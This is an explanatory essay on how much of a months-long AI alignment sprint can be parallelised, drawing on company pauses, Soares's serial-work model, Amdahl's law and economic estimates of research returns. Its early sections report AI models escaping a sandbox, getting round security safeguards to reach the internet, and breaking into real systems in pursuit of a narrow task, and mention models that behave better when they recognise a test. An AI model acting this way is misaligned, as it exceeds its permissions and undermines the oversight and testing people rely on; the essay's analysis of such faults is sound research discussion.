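# Serial time and parallel effort in a months-long alignment research sprint

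## What a months-long alignment sprint is and where its time goes

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. At the companies that build the most capable systems, it competes for staff and computer chips with the work of making the next system more capable. An alignment sprint is a period of months in which one of these companies stops or slows the advance of its models and moves most of its researchers, chips and AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) onto alignment.

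A developer can do this without falling behind only while it has a lead. The lead is the time a competitor would need to reach the leading developer's current capability, and people who have published sprint plans assume leads of one to twelve months. Real leads seem to be about that long. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, says in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that each American developer is usually only a few months ahead of the next, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A lead can also shrink if competitors speed up, even when the gap in capability stays the same. According to ABC News, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A competitor that doubled its pace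 in the same way would close a given gap in half the time.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, calls such a plan "burning the lead". One careful company, or several acting together, stops just before building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and researches alignment for as long as its lead allows, so a six-month lead gives it six months. It then releases a system it hopes is aligned, just before less careful competitors reach superintelligence. Alexander would burn the lead as late as possible so that researchers can work with the most advanced AIs. The sprint would therefore begin with a model nobody has had long to study, and its end date would depend on the competitors' progress.

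### Pauses so far

The nearest real cases are smaller. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it was running in. Lotz, in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), dates a training delay at OpenAI to September and attributes it to an internal model that got round security safeguards to reach the internet without authorization.

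Anthropic followed at the end of November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that it had postponed pretraining (the long initial stage of training) for its next model from November to January. The company wanted to use the delay, which was to last at least six weeks, to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects from pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and inference (running finished models).

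That does transfer people, but delaying a training run is much less than a sprint because the rest of the research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled the six-week delay and found that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause might have happened anyway, since a company that has just finished pretraining one generation of models would spend the next weeks refining them.

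The staff and compute that a developer frees for alignment depend on what it pauses. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, allows for a narrow pause, which stops only a company's frontier training runs, and a wider one, which also stops small-scale capabilities research. The wider pause frees more people and more research compute (the chips used for experiments, rather than for serving customers or running AI agents). But Irving would move the freed staff to products as well as to alignment, so counting everyone who leaves capabilities work would overstate what the alignment effort gains.

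### What the researchers would be doing

Alignment research covers activities that use time in quite different ways, and a single fault can illustrate four of them. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were being evaluated with their cyber safeguards deliberately off, and a misconfigured test environment had given them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and a similar incident to weak operational security and two alignment faults, one of them a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

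Researchers run tests to find out how common that fault is. They might build a few hundred simulated assignments in which the quickest way to finish is to break into somebody else's server, run the model on all of them, and count how often it does so. The hard part is making the assignments realistic, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

In retraining, researchers try to remove the fault. Anthropic's *Alignment*, a description of the company's alignment team, mentions developing "methods, environments, and datasets" for this purpose. Here, researchers might collect examples in which a model is denied access and stops to ask, train the model on them, and then repeat the tests. They would add new assignments to see whether the model has learned something general or only those examples.

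Researchers can also examine the model's internals. A neural network turns its input into an answer through a long series of calculations, and some patterns in the resulting numbers correspond to recognizable concepts. If the pattern for "this will harm someone" is active while the model breaks in, ignorance of the harm doesn't explain the break-in. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists how well developers can look inside a model as one factor in whether people lose control of it.

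Theory means working out, by argument or proof, when a certain kind of training will produce good behaviour in situations that no test covered. A theorist may need no chips, but may also spend months on a line of thought that leads nowhere. Not everyone would give theory a share of a sprint. On its Alignment Science Blog in 2025, Anthropic set out the position that theory is not tractable in the short term, while existing practical techniques can probably align early human-level systems, at least under ideal circumstances. This is a working assumption, and Anthropic acknowledges that it means largely giving up on highly confident, principled arguments that a system is safe. Someone who accepts it will fill the sprint with testing and retraining, and will care a great deal about how fast those two can go.

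### Serial time and parallel effort

Serial time is the calendar time taken by steps that must follow one another. For example, researchers have to find a fault through testing before they can retrain the model to remove it, and then test again to see whether the retraining worked. Parallel effort is work that multiple people, AI agents or chips do at the same time.

Serial time and parallel effort are easy to confuse because both are measured in weeks. Five researchers who work together for eight weeks put in forty person-weeks. Whether forty researchers could do the same job in one week depends on how much of it consists of steps that can't start until others finish.

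Project planners find this out by drawing the steps and their dependencies. The longest chain of dependent steps is the critical path, and it sets the shortest possible duration of the project. Suppose one group needs three weeks to build a test, another needs one week to collect training examples, and training can start only when both have finished. Of these two steps, only building the test is on the critical path. Ten more people collecting examples would finish them in a day or so, but training would still begin on the same date.

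In experimental work, the measure to watch is turnaround, the time from having an idea for an experiment to having a result that can guide the next one. Turnaround includes much more than the computer's running time. Writing the code, queuing for chips, discovering a bug in the first run and arguing about what the results mean all count, because each delays the next experiment.

### What a developer can add, and what still holds it up

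A developer starting a sprint can add people, chips and AI agents. It will face three kinds of delay: waiting for results, learning the model and its tools, and agreeing on what to do next. Adding resources shortens some of these delays much more than others, and can lengthen some of them.

Extra chips mainly reduce the time spent waiting for results. They shorten a training run if its calculations can be spread over more machines, and they shorten the queue if researchers have been competing for hardware. Beyond that, they let a team run more experiments, but each one takes just as long. Extra people do little to speed up an experiment that is already running.

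Learning takes longest for the people the sprint brings in. During ramp-up, a newcomer is not yet fully productive and takes up colleagues' time, so at first they can reduce the team's output more than they add to it. If forty experienced alignment researchers each spent one day a week teaching, the sprint would lose the equivalent of eight full-time researchers while the teaching lasted. Staff who move over from pretraining presumably have less to learn than outsiders because they already know the company's models and computing systems, but they still have to learn which alignment tests mislead and which ideas have already failed. Under a plan like Alexander's, even the veterans have some learning to do, because the model is new.

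AI agents could help with both problems, because a developer can start thousands of them in an afternoon. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments by itself. Such agents can go furthest without supervision on scorable problems, where a program can measure progress without expert judgement. On other problems, somebody has to read what they produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff have built tools to keep track of the agents, which helps, but building them also takes work.

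The last delay comes from using this reading to decide which results to believe and which direction to drop before a new round of experiments. That may take an afternoon with one team, but it can take much longer with thirty teams and many write-ups from agents. The people whose judgement matters most are also likely to be in all the meetings.

### A 26-week example

Suppose, as a plausible example, that building a test takes three weeks, training a model takes two, and analysing the results takes three. One round of research then takes eight weeks, so a 26-week sprint has room for three rounds, with two weeks left over.

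With ten teams on the problem, the developer can run ten different rounds in parallel and thirty over the whole sprint, ten times as many as with one team. But each team still has time for only three rounds. If a solution takes four steps, and each step depends on the results of the one before, all ten teams will run out of time after the third step.

The table gives the effect of other changes to the same sprint, one at a time.

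| Change | Length of a round | Full rounds per team in 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 weeks | 3 |
| Ten teams instead of one | 8 weeks | 3 |
| More chips make training twice as fast | 7 weeks | 3 |
| More chips make training four times as fast | 6.5 weeks | 4 |
| Agents halve the time to build a test | 6.5 weeks | 4 |
| All three steps take half as long | 4 weeks | 6 |
| A team of newcomers first spends four weeks learning | 8 weeks | 2 |
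| Teams need two weeks between rounds to agree on the next one | 8 weeks | 2 |

The number of rounds that fit in the sprint changes only in whole steps. Doubling the speed of training leaves five spare weeks at the end, which is too short for another round, although the developer may have paid for twice the chips. A week of discussion between rounds uses up exactly the two weeks of slack, and with one more day the team would not get its third result in time. Anthropic's six weeks would not cover one round at these durations unless part of the work was already under way.

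The limit of three rounds holds only if each round has to wait for the last. If researchers have ten candidate fixes for a fault and exactly one works, a single team trying one fix per eight-week round will need five and a half rounds on average, or 44 weeks. Ten teams each trying a different fix will have the answer in eight weeks. Extra effort replaces calendar time almost perfectly in this case because the delay came from having too few people, not from the problem itself. But if nobody has a second idea until they have studied how the first one failed, ten teams will still wait eight weeks for that failure, although they will learn more from it than one team would.

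Rounds can also partly overlap. A developer could have a second group build the next test while the first group spends five weeks training and analysing. The first round would still take eight weeks, but each later one would add only five, so four rounds would take 23 weeks. However, the builders must choose the next test before they know the last result, so some of the tests will turn out to be the wrong ones.

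The evidence therefore has to show how much of the calendar time a developer lacks it can replace by adding people, chips and agents. How much time alignment needs in total is a separate dispute. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and doubts that the answer is only a year or two away even with AI speeding up the research. To finish the work in six months, a sprint would have to go ten times as fast as a developer's ordinary effort if the work would normally take five years, or twice as fast if it would normally take one.

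## Which alignment work has to be done in sequence

Whether three rounds of research are enough depends on which steps have to wait for others, and alignment researchers have disagreed about that for more than a decade. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) suggested that slower economic growth might improve humanity's chances of building friendly AI (FAI), an early name for aligned AI. People who don't care about safety can assemble an AI from many separately made parts, but safety work looked to Yudkowsky more mathematical and more dependent on insight, so a bigger, richer field would speed it up less. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply, explains that insights build on one another, so a later one has to wait for the earlier one.

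Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, did not share this worry. In an interview quoted in *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?*, he said he thought that speeding up safety and capabilities research together would matter little for alignment. This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view, but Christiano was weighing the effects of faster progress as a whole and did not discuss which safety tasks have to follow one another.

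### A toy model with a 25-year floor

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment, gave a numerical example of the argument in 2022. Suppose that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any mental task a person can) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thinks a more realistic scenario is 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also yields 900 useful person-years. The remaining 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them.

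Researchers can work on the four long pieces in parallel, but each takes 25 years, so the whole job takes at least that long. If AGI is 26 years away, there is a year to spare. Now suppose that some line of research would complete all 900 divisible person-years at once, but would also help people build more capable AI and so bring AGI two years closer. The project would then fail, even though this research would do nine tenths of the work and shorten the available time by only a thirteenth. AGI would arrive after 24 years, with 996 of the 1,000 person-years done and a year left on each long piece. Hiring more people wouldn't help, because nobody can start the last year of a long piece until the first 24 are done.

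Soares was arguing with researchers who justified work on AI capabilities by saying that it advanced alignment even more. In the model, a six-month sprint is worth exactly six months of delay. If AGI would otherwise arrive after 24 years and eight months, the delay leaves enough time to finish the long pieces, even if everyone who moved to alignment did nothing. If AGI would otherwise arrive after 24 years, the sprint fails no matter how many people join it. Even the divisible pieces take five years each, so none could be started and finished during the sprint.

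Soares chose these numbers for illustration and says that the real research landscape is more complicated. If the same 100 person-years came as twenty pieces of five years each, 200 people could finish everything in five years, and losing two years out of 26 would do no harm. If there were only one 25-year piece, making up 2.5 per cent of the work, losing two years would still leave too little time. So the length of the critical path matters far more to a planner than the share of alignment work that is serial, and Soares offers no evidence that this length is 25 years rather than, say, 25 weeks.

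### Which real work falls where

Soares described which kinds of research can be divided among many people and which must be done in sequence. The clearest example of divisible work would be studying the mind of an AI that already exists. With good enough tools for looking inside it, many researchers could each examine a different part or behaviour. Soares doubted that the tools would be ready, but could imagine most of the total effort going into such work.

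Working out the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is at the other, more serial end of the range. Soares compares it to Einstein's work on general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, where one person had to spend years rethinking a subject. It can take even longer when a field has grown up around subtly wrong ideas, as fields often do, because replacing them may take a new generation that was trained in those ideas but isn't attached to them. A field that needs three such replacements will struggle to fit them into five years, however many people it has.

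Much of current alignment research can be only partly done in parallel. Soares's rule of thumb is that work is easier to divide the closer it is to observing how present systems behave, and harder the more it depends on having a good theory. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, includes both kinds of work. Somebody has to find a method that works on a given type of network before a hundred people can apply it to a hundred parts of that network.

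In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) sorts alignment work by how soon AI will be able to do it. Running an experiment to a clear specification comes soonest, followed by open-ended technical work, then making a vague worry precise, and finally choosing research directions. One of Africa's examples of open-ended work is debate, a method in which AIs argue opposite sides of a question so that a weaker judge can tell which is right. Google DeepMind's research on debate went slowly despite strong teams and good automation, because many of the obstacles were hard to foresee. For example, the members of its AI juries were too alike in their judgements. A team can't plan around an obstacle it hasn't foreseen, or have a second team solve it in advance.

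Africa thinks most research programmes are stuck at making a worry precise. Three of the five Africa considered had explicitly said that they lacked the right well-defined questions. For instance, before anyone can test for "deceptive alignment" (a model behaving well only to get through training), someone has to define it precisely enough to tell whether a test actually measures it. That is conceptual work, but on a much smaller scale than developing general relativity.

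Applied to the activities of a sprint, these distinctions come out roughly as follows.

| Work | What people can do at the same time | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model's behaviour | Write and run many tests | Replacement tests, if the model turns out to recognize the first ones |
| Retraining | Try many candidate fixes | Fixes that somebody thinks of only after seeing how others failed |
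| Examining internals | Apply one method to many parts of the model | Nearly everything, until somebody has a method |
| Making a worry precise | Propose many definitions | Building the tests, until somebody has chosen a definition |
| Inventing new concepts | Follow separate hunches | Any work that uses the concept |

### Easy to check is not the same as easy to divide

Research that is easy to check might also be easy to divide. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts alignment research by how people can evaluate it. Some of it aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. A lot of it resembles ordinary experimental science, where a good interpretation predicts the results of further experiments. Carlsmith reserves the term "conceptual research" for work that people can judge only by thinking and arguing about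 it, such as an overall strategy for safety or an account of how AI might become dangerous.

By this definition general relativity isn't conceptual research, since mathematics and observation could confirm it, yet it is one of Soares's main examples of work that has to happen in series. Both classifications make sense, because physicists had good ways to test relativity once it existed, but these didn't shorten the years Einstein spent finding it. If a field already has guesses, quick checks help a great deal by letting it try many of them at once.

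Work that looks like plain measurement can also depend on an idea nobody has had yet. In the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one critic describes looking up how long the brain takes to reabsorb signalling chemicals, and finding one figure of about one millisecond and another of about ten. The critic's explanation is that one experiment rested on a wrong assumption about what it was measuring. A hundred laboratories could have repeated both experiments and got the same two numbers. Carlsmith replied that experiments could test this explanation once someone proposed it, which seems right, but the tests still have to wait for that proposal.

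Alignment testing can have the same problem. Suppose forty people build thousands of assignments in which a model might break into a server, but the results actually reflect whether the model can tell that it is in a test. Ten times as many assignments would measure the wrong thing more precisely. With more people, someone might be more likely to notice the mistake, but probably not if they are all writing assignments to the same template.

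### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

In 2023 Soares added that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. But skilled newcomers with the vision to lead research nearly always pursue their own direction. Soares names Yudkowsky, Christiano and three later arrivals (John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy) and sees almost no way that any of them speeds up the others. Assistants and the occasional like-minded colleague might make one such leader about twice as fast. Soares had also tried several ways to get leading researchers to work in the same direction, without success.

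Soares's explanation is that the space of possible approaches is enormous. Most people can't make progress without an intuition to guide them, and people with promising intuitions are rare and their intuitions differ. In the extreme case, every approach would work but take 30 years, so the answer would arrive 30 years after the first researcher began, no matter how many others joined. Soares grants that real approaches take different amounts of time, so extra people help somewhat.

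The twofold speedup is hard to reconcile with the earlier toy model. If assistants can double the pace of the person doing a 25-year piece, it takes twelve and a half years, and losing two years out of 26 no longer matters. Perhaps the 25 years already include the assistants, but Soares doesn't say so. Expecting four times the people to finish in a quarter of the time is also a very demanding standard. As one reader pointed out, almost no large project meets it, and economists have models of how far short they usually fall. Failing to meet it therefore doesn't distinguish alignment from other large projects, such as building a power station.

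#### Engineering

Another reader objected that Soares's examples come almost entirely from mathematics and theory, which may be the most sequential work people do, and that engineering is much easier to divide among people, as wartime projects suggest. The reply was that alignment had not yet become an engineering problem, but that a huge number of engineers could work on it in parallel once somebody knew how to do it in principle. Luke Muehlhauser had made a similar distinction in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), where he argued that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into working technology but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out.

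The two sides agree that engineering work can be divided among many people, but they disagree about how much of alignment research has become engineering. That share has been growing. Carlsmith notes that as AI systems improved, researchers became able to test what had been mostly theoretical ideas about deceptive alignment and about supervising AI on work that people can't easily check. A sprint that begins now has more work for engineers than one in 2013 would have had. Judging by Africa's account, though, there are still plenty of questions that nobody has made precise enough to hand over.

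#### Separate bets

Several readers thought the failure to stack did much less harm than Soares feared. The field needs only one approach to succeed, as with the ten candidate fixes in the 26-week example.

To illustrate one version of this reply, suppose each approach takes 30 years on average but is equally likely to succeed in any given month. With ten independent approaches, the first success comes after three years on average. With sixty, it comes after six months, the same time it would take if everyone worked on a single project and their efforts added up perfectly. In a 26-week sprint, sixty approaches would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with less than 2 per cent for one.

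The weak point is the assumption that research is as likely to succeed in its first month as in its three-hundredth. Suppose instead that every approach needs five years before it can succeed, and another 25 on average after that. Sixty approaches pursued in parallel would then produce their first success after five years and five months on average. Even with six thousand, none that started during the sprint could succeed before it ended.

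However, the minimum starts on the day somebody began the work, which may be long before the sprint. A developer could do better by giving staff and chips to approaches that are already years old than by starting sixty new ones. The calculation also assumes that the bets are independent. If sixty teams all rely on the same misleading test, they will probably fail together. Finally, it assumes that the developer has sixty people who can each lead a direction of research.

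#### The habits of the field

Alignment researchers may also be able to combine their efforts but not do so. One commenter blamed the online community where much of the early work appeared, whose members preferred inventing their own frameworks to reading and extending other people's. Academic researchers, by contrast, have to build on earlier work to get published. Another commenter thought Soares's failed attempts showed little, since a good researcher won't necessarily be good at managing a group and should expect to fail many times while learning.

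If habits are the cause, a company is well placed to change them. Staff in a sprint would share managers, tools and a model to study, whereas the people on Soares's list had their own research programmes and no common employer. Academic papers often build on one another, but this is weak evidence that researchers can speed up each other's work, because a paper can build on those it cites without anyone having finished sooner. Another commenter, writing from experience in academia, guessed that two competent people interested in the same topic have between a one in 200 and a one in 1,000 chance of making each other more productive on a new problem. If that guess is roughly right, better management would leave most of the difficulty in place.

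Soares's evidence that a handful of leaders went their own ways can't settle whether the problem forced them apart or nobody had given them a reason to work together. In either case, a developer who puts everyone on one approach gives up the advantage of separate bets, so doing this makes sense only for work where the developer already has good reason to think the approach is right.

### Turning compute into alignment

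In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues that alignment needs productive ways to spend more and more computing power, not one clever idea. The computing power would go toward making models follow people's intent, making them honest, monitoring them, and keeping large groups of agents aligned. Anthropic's experiments, in which AI agents reduced measurable alignment failures and outperformed experienced researchers' ideas, are an example of what this could look like.

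This is much better for a sprint, since chips and agents are a leading developer's most plentiful resources. But the work still takes serial time. Barak expects it to require multiple iterations of experiments, with AI helping but not acting as a "magic bullet". If each iteration depends on the results of the one before, the limit on rounds in the 26-week example still applies.

Barak's earlier essay, *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), compares AI safety to computer security, where protection comes from many imperfect layers. Different teams can build different layers at the same time, but some layers are useful only if others are already in place. For example, finding a flaw in software does little good without a system for sending users a secure update. People can also cause delay by being slow to adopt what researchers have learned. The weaknesses of MD5, a method for producing digital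 fingerprints of files, were known in 1996, but many systems still used it in 2020.

Barak therefore wants developers to devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their compute to safety at all times, rather than prioritizing safety for one period and productivity afterwards. He was arguing against the hope that an AI scientist would solve alignment just before powerful AI came into wide use, but his objection also applies to a sprint. A developer that has neglected its monitoring systems for years will have to use part of its lead to build them, leaving less time for research than if it had maintained them.

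### What the sprint is meant to finish

How much of the work has to be done in sequence depends on the sprint's goal. Carlsmith distinguishes aligning a superintelligence from the more modest goal of building an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that the modest goal mainly requires a lot more of the experimental work researchers already do. At some point on the way to a safe superintelligence, he expects to need conceptual work that can't be checked by experiment, and he hopes AIs will do much of it. A sprint with the modest goal can therefore do most of its work in parallel, but one that aims for a safe superintelligence in six months also has to fit in the long chains of thought that worry Soares.

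AI might complete those chains faster than people do, because a faster or better thinker can shorten a chain even when adding more thinkers can't. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes this point about automated research in general, where AI systems could develop better research judgement much faster than people do, as well as growing in number. Conceptual work might gain more than experimental work, because an AI that is only thinking doesn't have to wait for a training run. Africa was less hopeful in March 2026, expecting AI to roughly double the speed of turning vague worries into precise questions, with no larger jump for 18 months.

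Even a twofold speedup could be valuable if it applies to work that holds up other work. Suppose a sprint involves 300 person-months of testing and retraining, and half of that can't begin until one or two people have spent four months working out exactly what to test for. A staff of sixty finishes the first half in two and a half months, waits until the end of the fourth month, and completes the job after six and a half months, too late for a six-month lead. A staff of 300 finishes in four and a half months but spends most of that time waiting. If AI help cut the time needed for the definition to two months, the original sixty would never have to wait and would finish in five months. If somebody had settled the definition before the sprint began, 300 people could do the whole job in a month.

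## Models of how progress depends on people, compute and time

The 300 researchers in that example spent most of their time waiting for a step that only one or two people could do. Computer designers face the same problem when they combine many processors, and in 1967 one of them, Gene Amdahl, pointed out how severely it limits a machine's speed. Economists have a separate formula for how much faster research goes when more people work on it at once. Amdahl's argument and the economists' formula together give a rough idea of how far a developer could compress a research programme, although nobody has measured the values they require for alignment research.

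### Amdahl's law and a 24-month programme

Amdahl's law comes from adding up time. Suppose a job takes T months, and a fraction f of that time goes on steps that extra workers can't shorten. If extra workers do everything else s times as fast, the whole job takes

fT + (1 − f)T/s

months, so it goes 1/(f + (1 − f)/s) times as fast as before. However large s becomes, the overall speed-up never exceeds 1/f.

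Even a tiny share of work that cannot be divided greatly limits the gain from working in parallel. *Digital Transformation of Enterprise Architecture* (Kale, 2019) gives the example of a program in which 99 per cent of the code can run in parallel. On 100 processors it runs only about 50 times as fast, because the remaining one per cent takes about as long as everything else.

Suppose an alignment programme would take 24 months at a developer's present staffing, and 30 per cent of this time goes on indivisible steps. The programme then has 7.2 months of indivisible work and 16.8 months of divisible work. If the divisible work goes s times faster, the programme takes 7.2 + 16.8/s months. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real share of indivisible work.

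Increasing the staff tenfold makes s less than ten, because people duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. A common way to model this is to raise the number of researchers to a power λ, called the parallelization exponent. If the staff grows by a factor of n, the divisible work goes n^λ times as fast. With λ = 1, ten times the staff would do this work ten times as fast. Doubling the staff speeds it up by 62 per cent if λ = 0.7 and by 32 per cent if λ = 0.4.

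| Staff | λ | s | Length of the programme | Length if agents also do half of the indivisible work ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | any | 1 | 24 months | 20.8 months |
| 10 times | 0.4 | 2.5 | 13.9 months | 10.6 months |
| 10 times | 0.7 | 5 | 10.6 months | 7.3 months |
| 10 times | 1 | 10 | 8.9 months | 5.6 months |
| 100 times | 0.4 | 6.3 | 9.9 months | 6.6 months |
| 100 times | 0.7 | 25 | 7.9 months | 4.6 months |
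| Unlimited | any | unlimited | 7.2 months | 4 months |

Even with unlimited staff, the programme would take 7.2 months, so a developer with a six-month lead can't finish it within that lead by hiring. Most of the time saved by hiring also comes from the first increases in staff. If λ is 0.7, increasing the present staff tenfold saves more than 13 months, while a further tenfold increase saves less than three.

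To get under six months, the developer has to shorten the indivisible part. The last column shows what happens if AI agents can do half of that part ten times as fast, perhaps because it is reasoning that one mind has to carry through from start to finish. That half then takes 11 days instead of 3.6 months, and the whole programme takes about 4 + 16.8/s months. This falls below six months once s passes 8.2, which requires about 20 times the staff if λ is 0.7 and almost 200 times if λ is 0.4. No developer could hire that many alignment researchers in time, but it might be able to start that many agents. The number it would need depends heavily on whether λ is higher or lower for agents than for people.

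In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones says that how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. In this example, the share matters more than the productivity. Making the agents a hundred times as fast as people, instead of ten times, would save another ten days, while having them also do the other half of the indivisible work at the original tenfold speed would save more than three months.

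All this assumes that the developer wants to finish a fixed job sooner. But a sprint has a fixed end date, so it may be more natural to ask how much of the job gets done by then. Sun and Ni (1992), in *Scalable problems and memory bounded speedup*, make the same distinction for computers, between fixed-size and fixed-time speed-up. With s = 5 and no help from agents, staff could finish all the divisible work in under three and a half months and spend the rest of a six-month sprint on the indivisible steps. They would complete 81 per cent of the programme if none of the divisible work had to wait for those steps. Whether that's a good result depends on which work is left, since Soares's toy project failed with nearly all of its work done.

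Amdahl's formula also assumes that the divisible and indivisible work are done one after the other. If a larger staff could do both at once, ten times as many people with λ = 0.4 would finish the divisible work in 6.7 months while some of them completed the indivisible chain in 7.2. The whole programme would then take 7.2 months instead of 13.9. A real programme would probably take somewhere between the two, because only some of the divisible work depends on the chain.

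### Where λ comes from, and how well anyone has measured it

Economists introduced λ to explain why technology doesn't advance in proportion to the number of scientists. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones to AI. In its simplest form,

rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology so far. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues define A by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. The exponent λ gives the return to effort that people make at the same time. The other exponent, β, describes how much harder ideas become to find once people have found the easy ones.

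Economists call the problem behind λ "stepping on toes". When two teams make the same discovery, the world gains only one discovery, whereas two factories that make a thousand cars each add two thousand cars.

Separating λ from β is difficult. In most historical data the number of researchers grows while ideas get harder to find, so disappointing progress could come from either a low λ or a high β. If research effort grows at a steady rate, technology grows λ/β times as fast, and the data give only that ratio. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats λ as measurable only jointly with other parameters. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) quotes an estimate of about 0.95 for the ratio at OpenAI. λ = 0.4 with β = 0.42 fits this estimate as well as λ = 0.7 with β = 0.74. The two pairs may give the same forecast of growth over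 decades, but in the 24-month example they differ by more than three months.

Even counting the researchers is hard. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, the economists who produced the OpenAI estimate, have measured research labour by the number of different authors who published in a field. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), defining the field too narrowly leaves out people in neighbouring fields who contributed to its progress, and defining it too broadly includes people who didn't. Either mistake distorts the estimate if the number of people counted grew at a different rate from the number who contributed.

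*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) statistically combines many published estimates and reports the lowest figure, an average of about 0.2. If that applied to a sprint, ten times the staff would do the divisible work 1.6 times as fast, and the 24-month programme would still take almost 18 months. But the estimates vary widely, and the paper reports some evidence that journals published them selectively. Estimates tend to be higher in studies that measure research by labour and lower in those that measure it by population. Most importantly, an economy of competing laboratories that keep secrets from one another may duplicate far more work than a single company where everybody can read the same results.

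Forecasts of AI progress can be quite sensitive to the value of λ. In the post *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, a reader of Tom Davidson's forecasting model lowered λ from 0.7 to 0.1. This added five years to the forecast timeline, but only two with Davidson's aggressive settings.

Combining λ with Amdahl's formula can also count the same delay twice. A λ measured from a whole industry's output already includes the effect of researchers waiting for one another, so it shouldn't be applied directly to the divisible part of the formula. It can't simply replace the formula either. If λ = 0.7 applied to the entire 24-month programme, ten times the staff would finish in 4.8 months, which is less time than the indivisible steps take. An exponent measured while staff numbers doubled or tripled is also weak evidence of what happens when they grow tenfold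 in a month.

### Can people replace chips?

The discussion so far has assumed that extra researchers have all the chips they need. If a developer adds only people, or only AI agents, the new workers may have to wait for the same machines. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and researchers who are short of chips can compensate by choosing their experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and adding people without adding chips eventually achieves almost nothing.

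Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this into the growth model:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here θ is a constant for overall productivity, φ plays the part of 1 − β, K is research compute and L is labour. The function F combines the two into a single quantity of research effort:

F(K, L) = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

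γ is the weight on compute. F has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles F, and any loss from having too many people working at once comes from λ. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, so Whitfill and Wu use K^γ × L^(1 − γ) instead.

F depends strongly on σ. The table shows F after labour increases and chips stay fixed, if the two inputs start equal and have equal weight.

| σ | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
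|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2 times | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much labor and compute AI companies bought. If a company buys much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper, it can probably substitute one for the other easily. They used 27 yearly observations of wages, headcounts, chip rental prices and training compute from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58, which suggested that people and compute were good substitutes.

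But a bigger model needs bigger experiments. Their second version replaces K with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. This number is research compute divided by the compute used to train that model, times a constant. (If researchers can learn everything they need from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the constant is 1,000.) This version gave σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra people achieve nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

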